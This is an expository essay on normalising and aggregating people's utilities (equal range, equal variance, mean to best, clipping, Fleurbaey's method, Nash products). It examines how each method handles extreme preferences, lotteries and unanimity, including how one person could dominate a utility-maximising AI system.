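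Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject equal range in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, using the case of Sophie. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Her family's lives are a minute part of the utilitarian scale, so under equal range she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

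The same thing can happen between people. Someone who sorts everything into acceptable and unacceptable uses her full scale on ordinary decisions, while someone whose scale allows for rare catastrophes and miracles uses hardly any of his. Rescaling to equal variance reduces the first person's advantage, because her utilities fall into two groups far apart and so have a large standard deviation.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument for equal variance. They treat a person's utilities for $N$ options as the coordinates of a point in $N$-dimensional space. If a person is indifferent between all the options, their point lies on the line where all coordinates are equal, and they have no effect on the decision. A person has more influence the further their point is from that line, so giving everyone equal influence means putting all the points at the same distance from it.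 Euclidean distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so equal distances mean equal variances. The same argument supports equal range if distance is measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate.

Their other argument uses an idea from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the result. Suppose we know nothing about what other people want, and we give one person's utilities slightly more weight. The chance that this reverses the group's choice between two options is proportional to the gap she sees between them. Her gain from the reversal equals that gap, so her expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between options is twice the variance of her utilities, so giving everyone the same expected benefit means giving everyone's utilities the same variance.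 If we consider only the chance of deciding the result, the argument supports equal mean difference instead.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equal variance, because it is the only method that both arguments can support. They leave open what rescaling is for. It might reveal how strong people's preferences really are, or supply a common scale if there is no fact about how their strengths compare. It might also deliberately reduce real differences in strength, so that a utility monster doesn't dominate everyone else.

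### Which options to count

All four measures depend on a list of options, and the obvious list is the options currently available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that using this list can make the group's preferences cyclic. Suppose ten people are choosing among three options. Four people rank C first, then B, then A. Three rank A first, then C, then B. Three rank B first, then A, then C. If the system rescales everyone's utilities for each pair, the gap between the two options is the same size for everyone, so the decision becomes a majority vote. B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4.

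Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to fix each scale once, over all the decisions that might arise. This also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another, which rescaling for each decision rules out. But it requires knowing where an option falls among everything that could ever be on offer, and they admit that often nobody will know this.

When the list of options is long, we have to decide what counts as a separate option. Suppose Ann wants only A, Bea wants only B, and neither wants C. The gap between the option each wants and the rest is the same for both. Then somebody adds a second copy of A to the list.

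| Method | Gap for Ann and for Bea, with A, B and C | Ann's gap with A listed twice | Bea's gap with A listed twice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Mean to best | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | A wins |
| Equal variance | 2.12 | 2 | 2.31 | B wins |
| Equal mean difference | 2.25 | 2 | 2.67 | B wins |

Of these methods, only equal range is unaffected when an option is copied. The others' sensitivity to copies is a practical problem for a system that picks among answers written by a language model, because the model tends to produce many versions of the same answer. One solution is to give each option a weight and split that weight among its copies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probability that the decision-maker would have given each option before learning anything about the world. Copying an option then doesn't change the rescaling, but the weights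 determine how much influence people have, and somebody has to choose them.

Armstrong adds a problem that weights don't fix as easily. Suppose half of a system's decisions are about medicine and half are about wine. Max cares only about medicine and Wendy cares only about wine. Each finds one of two possible rules good and the other bad, so they have equal influence under all four methods. Now suppose that questions about wine arrive equally often in blue or black ink, and the system could in principle follow a different rule for each colour. Nobody cares about the ink, but there are now four possible wine policies, and two of them please Wendy half the time. This bunches her utilities towards the middle and shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of √2. Equal variance divides by this smaller standard deviation, which gives her 41% more influence than Max. With a hundred shades of ink,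 she would have ten times as much influence as Max.

Equal mean difference has a similar fault, but equal range and mean to best don't, because Wendy's best, worst and average policies are worth the same as before. Armstrong considers the fault a serious worry for equal variance, since every real decision involves countless details that nobody cares about, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected. He finds the idea behind mean to best the most appealing, because the purpose of an agent with a single goal is to move the outcome from random to best. He can't see why the worst possible outcome should matter, as it does under equal range. Yet equal range, which he calls the dumbest of the methods, is the only one that passes all his tests.

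### Wanting one option out of many

The methods differ far more in how they treat extreme preferences than in how they treat duplicates. For three people who each divide the options into good and bad, the table shows the gap in utility between their good and bad options after rescaling.

| Preference over $N$ options | Equal range | Mean to best | Equal variance | Equal mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
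| Half good, half bad | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One good, the rest bad | 1 | about 1 | about $\sqrt N$ | about $N/2$ |
| The same, with $N$ = 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| One bad, the rest good | 1 | $N$ | about $\sqrt N$ | about $N/2$ |
| The same, with $N$ = 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |

To see where $\sqrt N$ comes from, take a person with a one-outcome preference, who assigns a utility of 1 to one of the $N$ options and 0 to the rest. Her average utility is $1/N$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{N-1}/N$, which is close to $1/\sqrt N$ when $N$ is large. Dividing her utilities by the standard deviation turns the gap of 1 into roughly $\sqrt N$. Her utilities hardly vary because she is indifferent between nearly all the options, so rescaling them to equal variance enlarges the one difference she cares about.

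Thomas Cederborg objects to equal-variance rescaling in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He imagines a powerful AI system that knows exactly what every human wants, rescales each person's utilities to equal variance and maximises the sum. One person, Bob, assigns the highest utility to one option and the lowest to every other. Cederborg concludes that Bob would take complete control of the system, even if billions of people regarded his favourite outcome as the worst possible.

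Suppose 8 billion people each find half the options good and half bad, and all of them find Bob's option bad and some alternative good. Their rescaled utilities favor the alternative by a total of 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰. Bob's option wins once $\sqrt N$ exceeds that total, which requires the number of options, $N$, to be more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Combining 68 separate yes-or-no decisions produces more options than that.

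Bob needs far fewer options if the others don't agree. Suppose each of them finds a random half of the options good, independently of everyone else. Their preferences then mostly cancel out, and even the most popular option leads by well under a million. A trillion options, or 40 yes-or-no decisions, give Bob a gap of a million, which is enough for him to win.

He can also outvote everyone when his outcome is uncertain. If the list is 10,000 times longer than it has to be for him to outvote everyone, his gap is 100 times larger than it has to be. The system would then adopt his attitude to odds and accept any gamble with more than a 1% chance of his outcome, even if the other 99% also went to an outcome that everybody else finds bad.

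Equal mean difference is worse because Bob's gap grows in proportion to $N$. With about 32 billion options, he outweighs 8 billion people who all oppose him. Under equal range, his gap never exceeds 1, so one person with the opposite preference cancels him out.

Even if nobody is like Bob, a milder version of his preference still has a large effect. If someone is satisfied with only one option in a million, equal variance gives her a gap of 1,000, enough to outvote 499 ordinary people. Cederborg argues that ordinary people are much easier to please. If Steve's ideal is a world where large numbers of people lead pleasant lives, we could change the people and their circumstances slightly in countless ways and he would be almost as happy. We could also vary his worst fears in countless ways and he would find the results almost as bad. An ordinary person therefore has many near-best and many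 near-worst options, so equal variance gives him a small gap.

If a system sampled the options instead of listing them all, Bob's influence would depend on the luck of the sample. One commenter on Armstrong's essay recommended some form of variance because a system can estimate it from a random sample, while checking every possible policy is usually impractical. But a sample of a million options out of 10²⁰ would almost certainly miss the one Bob wants, so his utilities would appear to have no variance. The system would then have to treat him as having no preference or divide by zero.

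Equal variance can give one person all the influence, even though it was supposed to guarantee an equal say. The argument from elections for that guarantee concerns the effect of a very small increase in someone's weight, and it relies on the assumption that her chance of deciding the result rises in proportion to the gap. That is a good approximation when she is a minor influence among many, but it fails when one person's gap is larger than everyone else's combined.

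### Why moral theories are different

Cederborg thinks that equal variance may still be reasonable for one person weighing moral theories, because she is choosing among a few actions she has already thought of, such as lying to a murderer or telling the truth. With ten actions, a theory that approves of only one gets a gap of 3.3 between approved and disapproved actions, compared with 2 for a theory that approves of five, which is a modest advantage. An AI system deciding how to reorganise the world would have a far longer list of actions, so the gap could be much larger. He adds that people often want to hurt each other, whereas it would be surprising if someone believed in a moral theory that aimed to hurt the other theories she believed in.

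The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want to fix the scale over every decision a person might face, which is also a very long list. A theory on which only one decision in 10,000 matters would get a gap of 200 when that decision came up, compared with 2 for a theory on which they all matter. In exchange, it would have no influence over the other 9,999. Bob gives up nothing, because the only decision that matters in his case, as Cederborg observes, is which AI system will be in charge from then on. Once that system exists, other people don't get more influence over later decisions in return.

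This suggests that equal variance is safest when a system makes many separate decisions of limited scope, and most dangerous when it makes one decision that settles all the rest. It is safer for a chatbot choosing among eight drafts of an answer than for a system that plans far ahead, because even a chatbot user who likes only one draft gets a gap of about 3 between that draft and the others.

### Fearing one option

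Mean to best limits Bob's influence. His average utility is close to his worst, so the distance from average to best is almost his whole scale, and his gap after rescaling is about 1, half that of an ordinary person. But the method gives too much influence to someone with the opposite preference. Suppose Fay fears one of $N$ options and is equally happy with all the others. Her average is only $1/N$ of her scale below her best, so dividing by that distance gives her a gap of $N$. With 10,000 options, she can outvote almost 5,000 people who each have a gap of 2.

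Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject mean to best because reversing a person's preferences shouldn't change their influence, and here it changes a gap of 1 into a gap of $N$. They make the same objection to a method proposed by Amartya Sen, which in effect equalises the distance from the worst option to the average and favours Bob instead of Fay.

Fay's power is less alarming than Bob's would be, because she can rule out only one option, and other people can usually find another that is nearly as good. But someone can dread many options at once. If she dreads a fraction $f$ of them, her gap is $1/f$. When the options are all possible sequences of actions, nearly all of them achieve nothing, and useful plans are a tiny fraction. A person who wanted the system never to do anything useful would then have an enormous gap against every useful plan.

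Armstrong's later *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the random option with a random dictator. Each person's scale runs from her best outcome down to what she could expect if a randomly chosen person decided everything. Useless flailing doesn't affect the calculation because nobody would choose it, and listing an option twice makes no difference. Bob's gap stays close to 1 unless others share his wish.

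The new baseline has a different bias, which Armstrong calls double counting. In the ten-person example, a random dictator chooses A 90% of the time. This leaves each of the nine who want A a tenth of her scale away from her best outcome, so rescaling gives her a gap of 10 between the two outcomes. The tenth person gets a gap of 1.11. The nine win by 90 to 1.11, or 81 to 1, because their numbers count once in the baseline and again in the sum.

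Suppose many people have different favourites but share the same second choice, which is worth half as much to each of them. Armstrong shows that the group would normally settle on this compromise. Now suppose it is the one thing Fay fears. No dictator would ever pick it, so the baseline is already perfect for her. The distance between the baseline and her best outcome is zero, so her weight becomes infinite. In such cases, Armstrong would choose only among the options that are best for her, on the ground that there will be plenty of them. This gives her an absolute veto over the compromise.

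### An odd number of stars

Equal range limits the influence of both Bob and Fay, but it does so regardless of what their preferences are about. Imagine Olga, who cares only about whether the Milky Way has an odd number of stars. Her scale runs from 0 for an even number to 1 for an odd one. Another person's scale runs from 0 for a lifetime of torture to 1 for the best life he can imagine. Suppose a system could make the number odd by adding a star, but doing so would move nine people with scales like his a tenth of the way towards torture. It would compare a gain of 1 with a loss of 0.9 and add the star.

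Most people would say that nine lives have become much worse and that nothing of comparable importance has happened to Olga. A defender of equal range could reply that the number of stars is what matters most to Olga, and that we have no right to call it trivial. That reply is consistent, but it shows that giving people equal influence is very different from having equal concern for how their lives go.

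A strange preference can also work against the person who has it. Suppose two people want the same everyday things, but one of them also cares about the number of stars, so much that this preference takes up 99% of her scale. Her everyday preferences have to fit into the remaining 1%, so if both people want the same slice of cake, the system gives the other person's wish about 100 times as much weight. Yet as long as nobody can add or remove a star, the two make identical choices, and a system that watched them couldn't tell which one cares about stars.

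One remedy is to measure the range only over outcomes the system could bring about. Armstrong does this by comparing the best and worst available policies, so the stars don't affect the range as long as they are out of reach. A commenter on an earlier essay, *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, gives a good reason for this restriction. Without it, someone could rig the result by adding impossible outcomes that one side finds wonderful or terrible and the other barely cares about.

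The same commenter also sees an argument against rescaling, which is that before anyone knows what is possible, people would want to agree on fixed weights, because everyone may expect to do worse if the weights depend on what turns out to be possible. Rescaling also makes influence depend on technology. Once the system can move stars, the star-lover's wish for cake loses 99% of its weight, although nobody's feelings about cake have changed.

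### Paying in utility or in dollars

A person's scale can also be set by what she would give up, rather than by statistics about a list of options. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong imagines that each person can pay to replace one situation with another, and sets her scale by the most she would pay. This gives equal range if she is paying to make every decision herself instead of having her worst enemy make them, and mean to best if a random process would otherwise decide. If she draws two outcomes at random and pays to get the better one, her average payment gives equal mean difference. Equal variance doesn't fit this pattern because it depends on squares of utilities.

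This makes the methods easier to compare and shows what each one assumes happens when a person doesn't get their way. It doesn't provide a common unit, though, because the payments are in each person's own utility. One reader asked what paying utility means, and another answered that it means accepting something worse in one part of your life to get something better in another. That makes sense for one person, but it doesn't let us compare two people. Olga and a man in severe pain would each give up everything else they care about, and the method gives us no way to tell whether those sacrifices are equal.

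The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's first essay, suggested rescaling utilities so that an extra dollar is worth the same on every person's scale. The value of a dollar depends on the small trade-offs that make up most actual decisions, whereas equal range depends on the best and worst cases imaginable, which may never come close to happening. Armstrong objected that a dollar measures only what someone wants at the margin, so two people with nearly identical preferences overall could get very different weights.

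A more basic difficulty is that some people hardly care about money. If a monk gets a millionth as much utility from a dollar as his neighbour does, the system multiplies all his utilities by a million relative to his neighbour's. Christiano proposed using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small fraction of everything a person owns. He also thought that people with no use for resources would be fairly harmless, since they were unlikely to ask for any. That is less reassuring when the decision isn't about resources, because a monk who wants everyone else to pray at dawn could get his way without asking for any.

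Christiano then noticed that he had made a sign error. He had assumed that the method gives less weight to a party that does well, but it gives more. The more money someone has, the less she gains from an extra dollar, so the more the method scales up her utilities. He worried that a moral theory with little money spent on it would be given less weight, get even less money, and end up with nothing.

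Suppose utility is the logarithm of the money spent. An extra dollar is then worth $1/x$ to a theory that has $x$ dollars, so the method multiplies that theory's utility by $x$. If two theories have 50 dollars each, and we are 60% confident in one and 40% in the other, the best division of the 100 dollars is 60 to 40. Recalculating the weights from there changes it to about 69 to 31. Each round multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so if we keep recalculating, the less likely theory's share shrinks toward zero.

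If we count two people equally instead, the spiral stops. But when one has 90 dollars and the other has 10, the method gives them weights of 90 and 10, and the sum is highest when the money is divided 90 to 10. Whatever division they start from is the best one by this measure. Christiano still thought the approach was sane for systems that learn people's values, though not for moral uncertainty. A developer who adds up prices like those Whitfill and Slocum collected already treats everyone's dollar as equal.

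## Clipping utilities and how it changes choices between lotteries

Rescaling multiplies all of a person's utilities by one number, so it can lower her influence but can't change which gambles she favours. Clipping can. With an upper limit $H$ and a lower limit $L$, hard clipping turns a utility $u$ into

$$c(u) = \min\{\max\{u, L\},\, H\}.$$

Anything between the limits stays as it was. A smooth bounded curve approaches its limits gradually instead. One such curve is

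$$g(u) = 20\tanh(u/20),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This curve barely changes utilities near zero and never quite reaches 20 or −20.

| Original utility | −100 | −20 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clipping at −20 and 20 | −20 | −20 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Smooth curve | −19.998 | −15.2 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 19.998 | just under 20 |

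Neither method ranks a worse certain outcome above a better one. Hard clipping can produce ties, since utilities of 100 and 1,000 both become 20. The smooth curve still places 1,000 above 100, but by less than 0.002, so when utilities are summed across people, a gain of 0.002 for somebody near zero would outweigh the difference.

Choices between lotteries depend on the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes, which clipping can change. The gap from 0 to 10 is a tenth of the gap from 0 to 100, but after clipping at 20 it is half. Clipping doesn't change the choices of someone who cares about only one outcome, because she has only two levels of utility and therefore only one gap. Clipping her utilities from 0, 0 and 100 to 0, 0 and 20 is the same as dividing them by 5. This reduces her influence on the group, but she is still just as willing to take a 1% chance of getting the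 outcome she wants.

The smooth curve also changes some ordinary choices. A coin toss between 4 and 17 has an expected utility of 10.5, so it beats a sure 10. Hard clipping at 20 doesn't affect this choice. The smooth curve scores the toss at 8.9 and the sure outcome at 9.2, so a system that uses it would reject the toss. Wherever a curve flattens, the system will reject some slightly favourable bets. A developer therefore has to choose between small distortions almost everywhere and complete indifference beyond a fixed point.

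### A gamble that everyone wants

Suppose a person values a modest outcome at 10, a large one at 100 and getting neither at 0. She can have the modest outcome for certain or a 20% chance of the large one. The gamble is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to her, so she prefers it. If a system choosing for her caps utilities at 20, it values the gamble at 0.2 × 20 = 4 and chooses the modest outcome. With the cap, the chance of the large outcome must exceed 50%, rather than 10%, for the system to choose the gamble.

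Developers might adopt a cap to stop one person's wishes from overriding everyone else's, but a cap can also change the choice when everyone agrees. If ten people all have these utilities and will share the same outcome, clipping lowers the gamble's total from 200 to 40, compared with 100 for the sure outcome. The system then chooses the sure outcome even though all ten prefer the gamble, which violates unanimity over lotteries.

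Economists often justify curves that flatten out as a way of caring about inequality. Fleurbaey objects in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) that such a curve makes the group more cautious than any of its members, even when each person is certain to end up as well off as everyone else. He asks how a concern about inequality could justify that caution.

Clipping would be right here if the 100 were an estimation error and the large outcome were really worth 20. An upper limit in effect treats every utility above it as an overestimate.

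A limit on utilities can also have a moral basis. Sufficientarianism holds that what matters is whether each person has enough, and *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) compares the threshold for having enough to a poverty line. One version of the view disregards whatever people have above the threshold. In its simplest form, it adds up utilities hard-clipped at that threshold, so the limit marks the point where a person has enough and isn't just a number picked for convenience.

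But Adler and colleagues also prove that giving absolute priority to people below the threshold conflicts with unanimity, even when everyone faces the same risk. Suppose the threshold is 20 and everyone is offered either 20 for certain or a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 19. Clipping lowers the gamble's expected utility from 99.19 to 19.99, so the system chooses the certain 20. It would do the same if the chance of getting 19 were one in a billion, because nothing above 20 can compensate for falling below it. With the smooth curve, the system would choose the gamble, since the curve gives some weight to the difference between 20 and 100.

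Adler and colleagues consider breaking ties between equal clipped totals by comparing utilities above the threshold. They prove that a group that does this can't be maximising the expected value of any score. Suppose one person is below the threshold and everyone else is above it. At each level she might be at, improvements for the others must raise the group's score, but by less than even a slight rise in her own level would. Each of her levels therefore needs its own range of scores, with no overlap between ranges. Every range contains a fraction, but there are more possible levels than fractions, so no such score exists. Adler and colleagues add that under this rule, a small change in circumstances can cause a large change in policy.

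A limit can even increase inequality. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) shows that a similar problem affects prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Prioritarians usually apply a curve that rises ever more slowly to each person's utility, then add up the results. Ord shows that this sometimes favors acts that lower total well-being, make things more unequal and give everyone worse prospects. Clipping at 20 can do the same. Suppose a coin toss gives two people either 40 each or nothing each, while the alternative gives one of them 19 and the other 17 for certain. The toss always leaves them equal and gives each an expected utility of 20. Clipping lowers the toss's expected total from 40 to 20, so the system chooses the unequal alternative, which has a total of 36.

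### Lower limits and catastrophe

An upper limit makes a system too cautious about gains, and a lower limit makes it too willing to risk large losses. Suppose the lower limit is −20 and a person must choose between a certain utility of −20 and a gamble with equal chances of −100 and 0. The gamble's expected utility is −50, so the person would prefer the certain loss. Clipping raises −100 to −20 and the gamble's expected utility to −10, so the system chooses the gamble.

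She would run at most a 20% risk of the large loss to avoid the small one. The clipped system would run any risk short of certainty, because it counts every loss above 20 as a loss of 20. The smooth curve is only a little better. It scores the small loss at −15.2 and the large one at almost −20, so the system would accept a risk of up to 76%.

The same limit affects decisions that involve no risk. If one person's loss of 100 counts as only 20, a system will impose that loss to spare three other people a loss of 7 each, because their losses total 21.

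The obvious remedy is to cap gains and count losses in full, as sufficientarians do when they disregard only what people have above the threshold. But this lets people gain influence through large losses. Someone who values her favourite outcome at 0 and every other outcome at −1,000 is unaffected by an upper limit of 20, and she can outweigh 999 people who each stand to lose 1. As in the ten-person example, whether a cap affects her depends on where the system sets her zero point.

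A developer could set the lower limit much lower, say at −1,000. The system would then take reckless risks only with losses beyond that point, but a claimed loss could count up to 50 times as much as a claimed gain. That seems a reasonable trade when the losses are real and someone can check them, but it is riskier when the only evidence is what people report.

### Clipping after taking expectations

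So far the system has clipped the utility of each outcome and then averaged the results, weighted by probability. It could instead calculate each person's expected utility first and clip that. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, and their expected utilities are within the limit, the system will then rank that lottery higher. Beyond the limit, it may rank the two equally, but in a single decision it won't favor the one everyone likes less.

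But the system's plans can change for no good reason. In the ten-person example with a cap of 5, suppose the system has to plan for the choice between A and B, which will arise with probability 1/4.

| | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead, clipping expected utilities | 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 | 20 × 1/4 = 5, within the cap | B |
| Once the choice arises | 9 | 20, capped at 5 | A |
| Planning ahead, clipping outcomes | 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 | 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 | A |

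The system plans to choose B and then chooses A. In the meantime, nobody has learned anything about either policy except that the choice has come up. The system would pay a small fee beforehand to commit to B and another later to get out of the commitment.

The plan favours B whenever the chance that the choice will arise is below 5/9. At 1/4 or less, the cap has no effect, because the tenth person's expected gain is at most 5. A person with intense preferences therefore does better if the system decides early, while the choice is still unlikely to arise, and whoever sets the timetable has some control over the result.

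Fleurbaey describes a more troubling inconsistency. In the example, a change in the climate will benefit either the tropics or the high latitudes and harm the other, and the resulting inequality would be terrible in both cases. If nobody knows which region will benefit, people's expected utilities may not fall, so a rule based only on expected utilities would rate the change harmless. A rule that clips expected utilities can even rate it an improvement. If two regions have 5 each at present, and the change would give 12 to one and 0 to the other with even odds, each region's expected utility under the change is 6. With a cap of 8, the present scores 10 and the change scores 12. Yet whichever region benefits, the result scores 8 + 0 = 8, so the rule ranks the change above the present even though the change is certain to leave things worse by the rule's own measure.

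The coin toss for one dose of medicine has the same problem. Once the coin has landed, the rule that adds up square roots of expected utilities ranks another toss above giving the winner the dose, so a group that followed the rule would never hand it over. Fleurbaey mentions a reply by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, in which the group works out expected utilities at one relevant time and then sticks to the plan. On this view, a second toss is unnecessary because the patients have already had their fair chance.

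Sticking to a plan means overriding the cap whenever the cap would change the choice. In the ten-person example, the system would have to give the tenth person her 20 while nine others lose out, because the choice had once seemed unlikely. This approach also requires a reason to calculate expected utility from one moment rather than an earlier one. Far enough back, some of the people did not yet exist, and it's doubtful that they had any expected utility to clip.

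If the system decides afresh each time, it loses the advantage that clipping expectations was supposed to have. For example, the system might choose how to treat Alice and Bob after a coin flip, with a cap of 20 each.

1. If the coin lands heads, the choice is between 15 for each of them and 40 for Alice with nothing for Bob. The system compares 30 with 20 and chooses the equal option.
2. If it lands tails, the options are the same with the names swapped, and the system again chooses the equal one.
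3. Before the toss, both of them expect 15 from this behaviour. Both would expect 20 if the system always chose the unequal option.

So Alice and Bob would both prefer a different plan, and the system makes the same choice it would have made by clipping the utilities of outcomes. Clipping expected utilities respects unanimous preferences between plans only if the system commits to a plan in advance.

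Developers may not always notice whether they are clipping utilities before or after taking expectations. For example, a preference model's score for the advice to take a drug may already average over recovery and side effects. In that case, clipping the score happens after taking expectations over the patient's risks.

### What the order of operations gives up

Clipping each person's utility for every outcome before taking the expectation keeps plans consistent, but it can favor a lottery that everyone likes less than the alternative. If each person's expected utility is clipped instead, unanimous preferences are respected within each decision, apart from possible ties, but a plan chosen at the start may be rejected partway through. By Harsanyi's theorem, any nonlinear cap has at least one of these faults.

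Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, reached a similar result by considering when a group assesses welfare. His first theorem requires that the group never choose an option when another would be better for everyone. It also imposes a linearity condition, under which it makes no difference whether the group assesses welfare before or after it learns how uncertain events turn out. Together, these conditions force the group to add up utilities. His second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition and requires the group to ignore irrelevant alternatives. The group can then either add up utilities or follow an egalitarian rule. Neither theorem allows a cap, which is a compromise between adding up utilities and equalising them.

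Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two versions of unanimity. Ex ante unanimity concerns what people prefer before they know the outcome, and ex post unanimity concerns what they prefer afterwards. Clipping outcomes violates only the ex ante version. When ten people all prefer a 20% chance of 100 to a sure 10, a defender of clipping can point out that four times out of five they will all wish they had taken the 10. But they knew those odds when they chose the gamble, so the defender needs another reason to think they chose badly.

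Different beliefs can be such a reason, as they were in the business partners' lawsuit. Mongin and Pivato stress that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend well to the framework economists usually prefer, in which people form their own probabilities. But the ten people here all accept the same odds.

### Undoing the curve

Fleurbaey proposes a way to limit intense preferences in a conflict without interfering with gambles that everyone shares. For each possible result, his method applies a curve to people's utilities, averages them and then reverses the curve. The answer is the utility that would be just as good if everybody had it. Only then does the method average over the odds:

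$$V = \sum_s p_s\; g^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(u_{i,s})\right),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of result $s$, $u_{i,s}$ is person $i$'s utility in that result, and $g^{-1}$ reverses the curve. Hard clipping won't work as the curve, because once 100 and 1,000 have both become 20, nothing can turn them back.

The smooth curve $g(u) = 5\tanh(u/5)$ has a limit of 5. With this curve, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.50 in the ten-person example, so the nine get the option they prefer, as they do under a cap of 5. If all ten people share a 20% chance of 100, their utilities are equal in every outcome, so reversing the curve after averaging restores the original utility. The gamble scores 20 against 10 for the sure outcome, so the system chooses the gamble.

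Fleurbaey derives the method from three requirements. The group should prefer one lottery to another if it leads to a better result whatever happens. It should follow the expected utility people share if they are certain to end up equal. It should respect unanimity when there is no risk. He proves that a group that meets all three must rank lotteries by the formula above or a more general version of it. These requirements are hard to fault and much weaker than Harsanyi's.

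The drawback is that the system needs information about people its decision doesn't affect. Suppose one person chooses between a sure 10 and a 20% chance of 100, while nine others keep what they have either way.

| What each of the nine others has | Score of the sure 10 | Score of the gamble | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | The sure 10 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 25.9 | The gamble |

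When the others have nothing, winning would put her far ahead of them, so the gamble gets a low value. When they have 100 each, winning would let her catch up. Someone who cares about equality may accept this, but a system advising one user would then have to find out how well off everyone else is. Fleurbaey acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a generation whose decisions would depend on how well people lived in the past.

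*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds that a version of the method can leave the dead out of the calculation only if it adds up people's utilities or uses a special formula based on multiplication. That formula allows any degree of concern about inequality, but only if utilities stay within certain ranges.

Adler and colleagues also object to how Fleurbaey's method ranks some lotteries. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 2 or nothing. With a curve that favours equality, the method ranks a lottery in which they win or lose together above one in which exactly one of them wins. Neither has any reason to prefer either lottery, since their own prospects are the same in both. A sum of clipped outcomes ranks the two lotteries equally, so in this respect it follows people's preferences more closely than Fleurbaey's method.

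### A limit on the total

A system could also limit the sum of everyone's utilities rather than each person's utility. When outcomes are certain, this limit can create ties but cannot reverse the ranking given by the plain sum. In the ten-person example, B beats A by 20 to 9 with no limit and by 15 to 9 with a limit of 15 on the total.

Capping total utility changes how the system handles risk. Suppose ten people can each have 6 units of utility for certain, or let a single coin flip decide whether they all get 20 or nothing. If the total is capped at 100, the sure option scores 60 and the gamble scores half of 100, so the system rejects a gamble that all ten people prefer. If each person's utility were capped at 20 instead, the gamble would score 100 and the system would choose it.

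| | Limit applied to each outcome | Limit applied to expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| On each person | Restrains intense preferences and keeps plans consistent, but can go against everyone | Restrains intense preferences and respects unanimity within a decision, but makes plans inconsistent |
| On the total | Makes the system cautious about large gains and can go against everyone | Same ranking as a plain sum, apart from ties |

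Capping total utility can also make helping someone in need count for nothing because other people are doing well. If nine people have 11 each and the tenth has 1, the total is 100. With a cap of 100 on the total, helping the tenth person adds nothing. With a cap of 20 on each person instead, her gain counts in full until she reaches 20.

Limits on individuals have the opposite weakness: they don't stop long shots involving large numbers of people. A 1% chance of giving a million people 20 each scores 200,000, more than the 180,000 for giving 20 to each of 9,000 people for certain. A limit on each person suits a developer who worries that one person will dominate, but only a limit on the total addresses the worry that the system will stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous total.

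### Adding logarithms

A curve can also restrain large utilities without having any upper limit. The best-known example is the logarithm. The system chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \ln(u_i - d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is a zero point for person $i$. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying the numbers inside them, and the mathematician John Nash proposed maximising this product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining. In his version, $d_i$ is what each person gets if the bargaining fails.

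Doubling someone's utility above the zero point adds 0.69 to the sum, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Raising one person's utility from 1 to a million adds 13.8, about as much as doubling the utilities of twenty other people, so extreme preferences can still determine the choice, but only if they are enormous.

The product has a great advantage over a cap in that it needs no common unit. Multiplying everything on one person's scale by 20 multiplies the product by 20 for every option, so the ranking doesn't change. Unlike a plain sum, however, the product requires a zero point for each person, and in the ten-person example the zero point determines the result.

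| Everyone's utility above zero beforehand | A multiplies the product by | B multiplies the product by | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁹ = 512 | 21 | A |
| 10 | 1.1⁹ = 2.36 | 3 | B |

If everyone starts at exactly zero, each policy leaves someone at zero, so both products are zero. A system that multiplies expected utilities can then do better with a lottery. If it chooses A with probability $p$, the product is $p^9 \times 20(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.9$. The tenth person gets B with a one-in-ten chance, and that chance would be the same if she valued B at 2,000.

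Clipping at −20 made a system indifferent to how far someone fell below that limit. The logarithm has the opposite fault near zero, because it makes any fall to zero infinitely bad. Each person therefore has a veto over every option that takes her to zero, however small her loss, and the logarithm isn't defined below zero. If the system takes logarithms of outcomes before it averages over the odds, it will refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of taking anyone to zero, no matter how much everyone stands to gain.

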